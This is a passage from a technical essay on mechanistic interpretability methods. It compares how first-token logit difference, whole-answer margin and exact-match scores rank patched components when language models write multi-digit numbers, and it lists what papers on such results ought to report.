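Most published comparisons of patching measures use one-token answers, where a first-token score covers the whole answer. These comparisons can show how sensitive a result is to the formula, but not what happens when a formula leaves out some of the digits.

Stolfo and colleagues, who traced arithmetic through GPT-J, used a measure built from relative changes in probability. Let $p$ be a probability in the unpatched base run and $p^*$ the same probability in the patched run, with $r$ the source answer and $b$ the base answer. The effect of a component is

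$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p^*(r)-p(r)}{p(r)} + \frac{p(b)-p^*(b)}{p^*(b)}\right]$$

If $u = p^*(r)/p(r)$ and $v = p(b)/p^*(b)$, this equals $(u+v)/2 - 1$. The same patch raises the logit difference by $\ln u + \ln v$. Both measures increase when the source answer becomes more probable and the base answer less probable, but the first adds the ratios and the second adds their logarithms.

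For the hundreds digit in the example, patch A has an effect of 27.5 by this formula and patch C has an effect of 7.2, so A looks 3.8 times as strong, compared with twice as strong by logit difference. Suppose the unpatched model had given the 6 a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and the patched probabilities stayed the same. The two effects would then be 2,255 and 750, and the gap between them would grow from about 20 to about 1,500, while the gap in logit difference would still be 3.19.

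The late MLPs that Stolfo and colleagues identified also stood out when they scored components by differences in log-probability. This is reassuring, but it is a mild test of whether the measures agree. Both measures use the same two probabilities, so for any one pair of prompts they can rank two components differently only if one has the larger $u$ and the other has the larger $v$. They can disagree more easily when averaged over prompts, because a few prompts with a tiny $p(r)$ can dominate the mean of the ratios.

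Zhang and Nanda tested this formula on GPT-J. Each prompt contained two worked examples followed by a problem, with operands up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. They started with 200 prompts and discarded those the model got wrong. They patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token and scored each patch by probability, logit difference and Stolfo's formula. They corrupted prompts either by replacing the operands or with random noise, and compared the two methods.

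With replaced operands, Stolfo's formula produced an extremely pronounced peak across the layers. Zhang and Nanda traced this to the first term, which is usually much larger than the second because its denominator, the probability of the original answer, is tiny. When the operands are replaced, the model gives a different answer high probability and the original almost none. Adding noise instead leaves the original answer's probability well above zero, so dividing by it magnified the effect much less.

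The corruption method also affected the results under the ordinary measures. For addition and subtraction, replacing operands concentrated the effects in particular layers up to four times as sharply as adding noise did. For multiplication the two methods nearly agreed, and in the same paper's experiments on factual recall, noise gave a peak two to five times as sharp. A reader can therefore infer little about how localised the arithmetic is from the height of a peak without knowing both the formula and the corruption method. These differences are in how far the peak stands out, and Zhang and Nanda do not report that it was in different layers under different formulas.

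Their results on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where one token completes the year, do show different components for different measures. When 01 replaced the starting year's last two digits, probability identified three attention heads (7.10, 8.11 and 9.1). KL divergence added head 6.9, and the logit difference added both 6.9 and 10.4. When noise was used instead, head 6.1 appeared to help the model according to probability but to hurt it according to the logit difference. Their test on completing Python documentation in a four-layer model showed a similar pattern, with the two strongest heads identified under every combination of measure and corruption. On this evidence, the measures tend to agree on the strongest components and differ on the weaker ones.

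Continuous and all-or-nothing scores can also give different results when the answer is a single token. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) patched a model that had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching the full residual stream removed 123.6% of the original logit difference between the names on average, so the average difference changed sign. But the prediction flipped in only 54.8% of cases.

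### Evidence from numbers of several digits

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used first-token logit difference, answer margin and exact match to score the same arithmetic patches on a digit-level model. Sun defined two multi-token measures but used only one to find circuits. Two recent studies made similar comparisons, which show that the disagreement in the invented example can happen in real models.

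#### Two parts of one activation

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studies addition and subtraction with results up to 99 in Gemma 4 12B, which writes one digit per token. It uses a training procedure called distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after layer 43 of 48. Swapping the values along these directions between two prompts usually swapped the answers.

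They then split the 22 directions into two groups. Nine carry everything that the unembedding matrix uses to tell one digit from another, and the remaining 13 have no direct effect on the digit logits. The two groups score very differently:

- By the first digit, the nine directions do nearly all the work. Editing them alone made the model write the new first digit with a probability of 94.7%, against 14.0% for the other 13.
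- By exact match, neither group does much alone. In separate trials, the nine directions produced the complete new answer 10.4% of the time and the 13 did so in 3% to 6% of cases, but editing both together succeeded in 74.5%.
- By the second digit, the 13 directions matter a great deal. When two possible answers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, changing only these directions from one to the other made the model write the second answer in 69.2% of cases. The probability of the first digit barely moved, from 0.963 to 0.965.

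The nine directions resemble patch A and the other 13 resemble patch B. This is partly a result of how Juan and colleagues selected the directions. They chose the nine for their link to the digit logits, so we would expect those to control the next digit. The effect of the other 13 on the following digit is a real finding. An experimenter with only a first-token score would have dismissed them, and that score is always zero for 52 against 57 because both numbers start with the same digit.

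The scores also diverged in some layers when the researchers tested multiplication. They edited an intermediate value, the part of the product that determines every digit except the units digit. In the late-middle layers, the score for that value was nearly perfect, but the scores for the complete answer were substantially lower, both with teacher forcing and in free generation. These layers would therefore appear more important in a paper that reported only the score for the intermediate value than in one that reported only a score for the complete answer.

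#### One neuron, ranked 1st and 31st

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to choose a number in a range such as 1 to 30. Every number in the range is a valid reply, so this isn't arithmetic, but the model still outputs the number digit by digit.

They ranked neurons that might influence the choice by two scores. The first measured how directly a neuron's output favours one first digit over another. The second used gradients to estimate the neuron's effect on the log-probability margin between two complete numbers, including the probability that each number ends there. The neuron they went on to study ranked 31st by the first-digit score and 1st by the whole-number score, so a shortlist of twenty based on first digits would have omitted it. But when the range was 1 to 40, switching it off raised the share of replies equal to 17 from 2% to 77% on new wordings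 of the request.

The gradient ranking covers an extra digit and also includes effects that pass through later layers, which the first-digit score excludes. We therefore can't attribute the gap between 1st and 31st to the extra digit alone.

A separate calculation isolates the digits better. Huang and Liu split the change in the model's distribution over answers into two parts, the change in the first digit and the change among numbers with the same first digit. Across 18 prompts, the first digit accounted for 40.9% of the total divergence. The other 59% came from shifts such as 17 to 15, which a first-token score cannot measure.

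On one prompt, that movement changed the reply. Increasing the neuron's activation just before the answer turned 17 into 15, and the model wrote 1 first in both cases. This prompt was chosen because its reply switched, and its initial margin between 17 and 15 was 0.39, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 prompts. The example therefore shows that such a switch is possible, but not how often it occurs.

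The follow-up experiments on this prompt show the opposite weakness, in exact match. Huang and Liu wanted to know which later layers carry the edit forward to the second digit, so they swapped the keys and values stored at the edited position, two layers at a time. Swapping unedited keys and values into the edited run restored 17 for all three pairs of layers they tried. Swapping edited ones into the unedited run never produced 15. Exact match therefore does not distinguish the pairs. The log-odds of 7 against 5 as the second digit do, with layers 32 and 33 accounting for about 68% of the original shift in either direction. The answer changed in one direction and not the other only because the edited run was 0.03 from the point where the answer changes, while the unedited run was 0.39 from it.

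The same edit also shows how much a margin depends on the rival answer. It raised the log-odds of 17 against 23 by 0.40, even though it lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49%. The probability of 17 fell because 15 gained, and the log-odds rose because 23, already very unlikely, lost proportionally more than 17.

### The missing comparison

An experimenter could compare all three measures on arithmetic with little extra computation. Each patch requires two runs on the base prompt, one followed by 685 and the other by 579, with the patch applied at the same place in both. These runs give every probability needed for the answer margin, and the logits at the "=" sign give the first-token difference. Exact match under greedy decoding can be computed without generating text, because the model would write 685 exactly when 6, 8 and 5 are each the top prediction in the first run. The prediction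 after the 5 shows whether the number would end there.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) uses part of this design outside arithmetic. It scores three-digit numbers in Qwen by the summed log-probability of their tokens and repeats the analysis with the first token alone as a control. It also shares computation between numbers that begin with the same digits, which makes it practical to score many candidates instead of two.

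The result of the comparison at the "=" sign is hard to predict. *Modular Arithmetic* argues that a model such as Gemma 2 9B needs only the next digit at each step and can defer the rest of the sum. If this deferral leaves later digits mostly absent at the "=" sign, they add little to the margin, and the first-token and whole-answer rankings should nearly agree. Juan and colleagues found the second digit already present at the end of the prompt in Gemma 4. However, their answers had only two digits, and their chat format put six more tokens after the "=" sign, so the model had more room to compute ahead. At the answer positions, the first-token score is zero for every component.

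### Choosing a measure for the question

The first-token logit difference is the right score for finding what makes the model write the first digit, and the margin is worse. In the example, the logit difference correctly ranks patch A first, whereas the margin ranks C first because of later digits. The two answers in each pair must have different first digits, and the patches should be applied at positions in the prompt.

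To measure effects on one digit, such as the tens, the experimenter should use the logit difference at that digit, after supplying earlier digits that both answers share. For example, 578 and 562 share the 5. The experimenter should patch both the "=" sign and the position where the model predicts the digit, since the computation may happen at either. Summing over the whole answer would again give C the highest score, although B has about twice C's effect on the tens.

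A search for components that affect the whole number should start with the answer margin, listed digit by digit, because it registers partial contributions to any digit. A high total still needs to be confirmed, as patch C shows, by patching the selected components together and checking for an exact match. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this use for discrete scores. Patching the components one at a time would fail even for a correct set, as it did for the two groups of directions in Gemma 4.

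To find out what changes the model's output, the experimenter has to let the patched model generate its answer freely or check the top prediction at each step. It helps to count the target, the original answer and anything else as separate outcomes. A flip rate that counts only changes to 685 would give A, B and C a score of zero, even though only A and B change the output.

### What a paper needs to report

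The name of a measure is not enough to interpret a result. In Juan and colleagues' replication on a second model, Ministral 3 14B, accuracy on image subtraction was 46.7% with teacher forcing and 33.1% in free generation. If both scores required every digit to be the top prediction, used the same pairs and stopped at the same token, they would be identical. The gap must therefore come from a difference in one of those details, and the paper used 512 test pairs in general but 128 for free generation. A reader needs to know the following about any arithmetic patching result:

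- How the tokenizer splits the actual answers, and how many tokens each has. Papers on numerical reasoning seldom mention this, as Baeumel and colleagues found.
- How the authors built the prompt pairs, how many pairs they dropped and for what reason, and how many of the rest share a first token or differ in length. Zhang and colleagues point out that different contrasts for the same task can yield systematically different circuits.
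- Which component, layer and token position each patch replaces, and whether it acts once or at every generated digit.
- The formula of the score, including which tokens it covers, whether it counts the end of the number, and any correction for length or floor on small probabilities. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, for example, adds $10^{-12}$ to each probability before taking the logarithm, so no token can contribute less than about −27.6.
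- Where the earlier digits come from: the source answer, the base answer, a shared prefix or the model itself.
- The scores of the unpatched runs, and whether the authors averaged ratios or divided averages.
- The effect on each digit separately, with the target number spelled out wherever a carry allows more than one.
- A sample of what the patched model wrote, with the share of outputs that were neither the base nor the source answer.
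- The cut-off for calling a component important. For attention heads in the name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda required an effect two standard deviations from the mean, and a different cut-off could add or remove the weaker heads on which measures tend to disagree.
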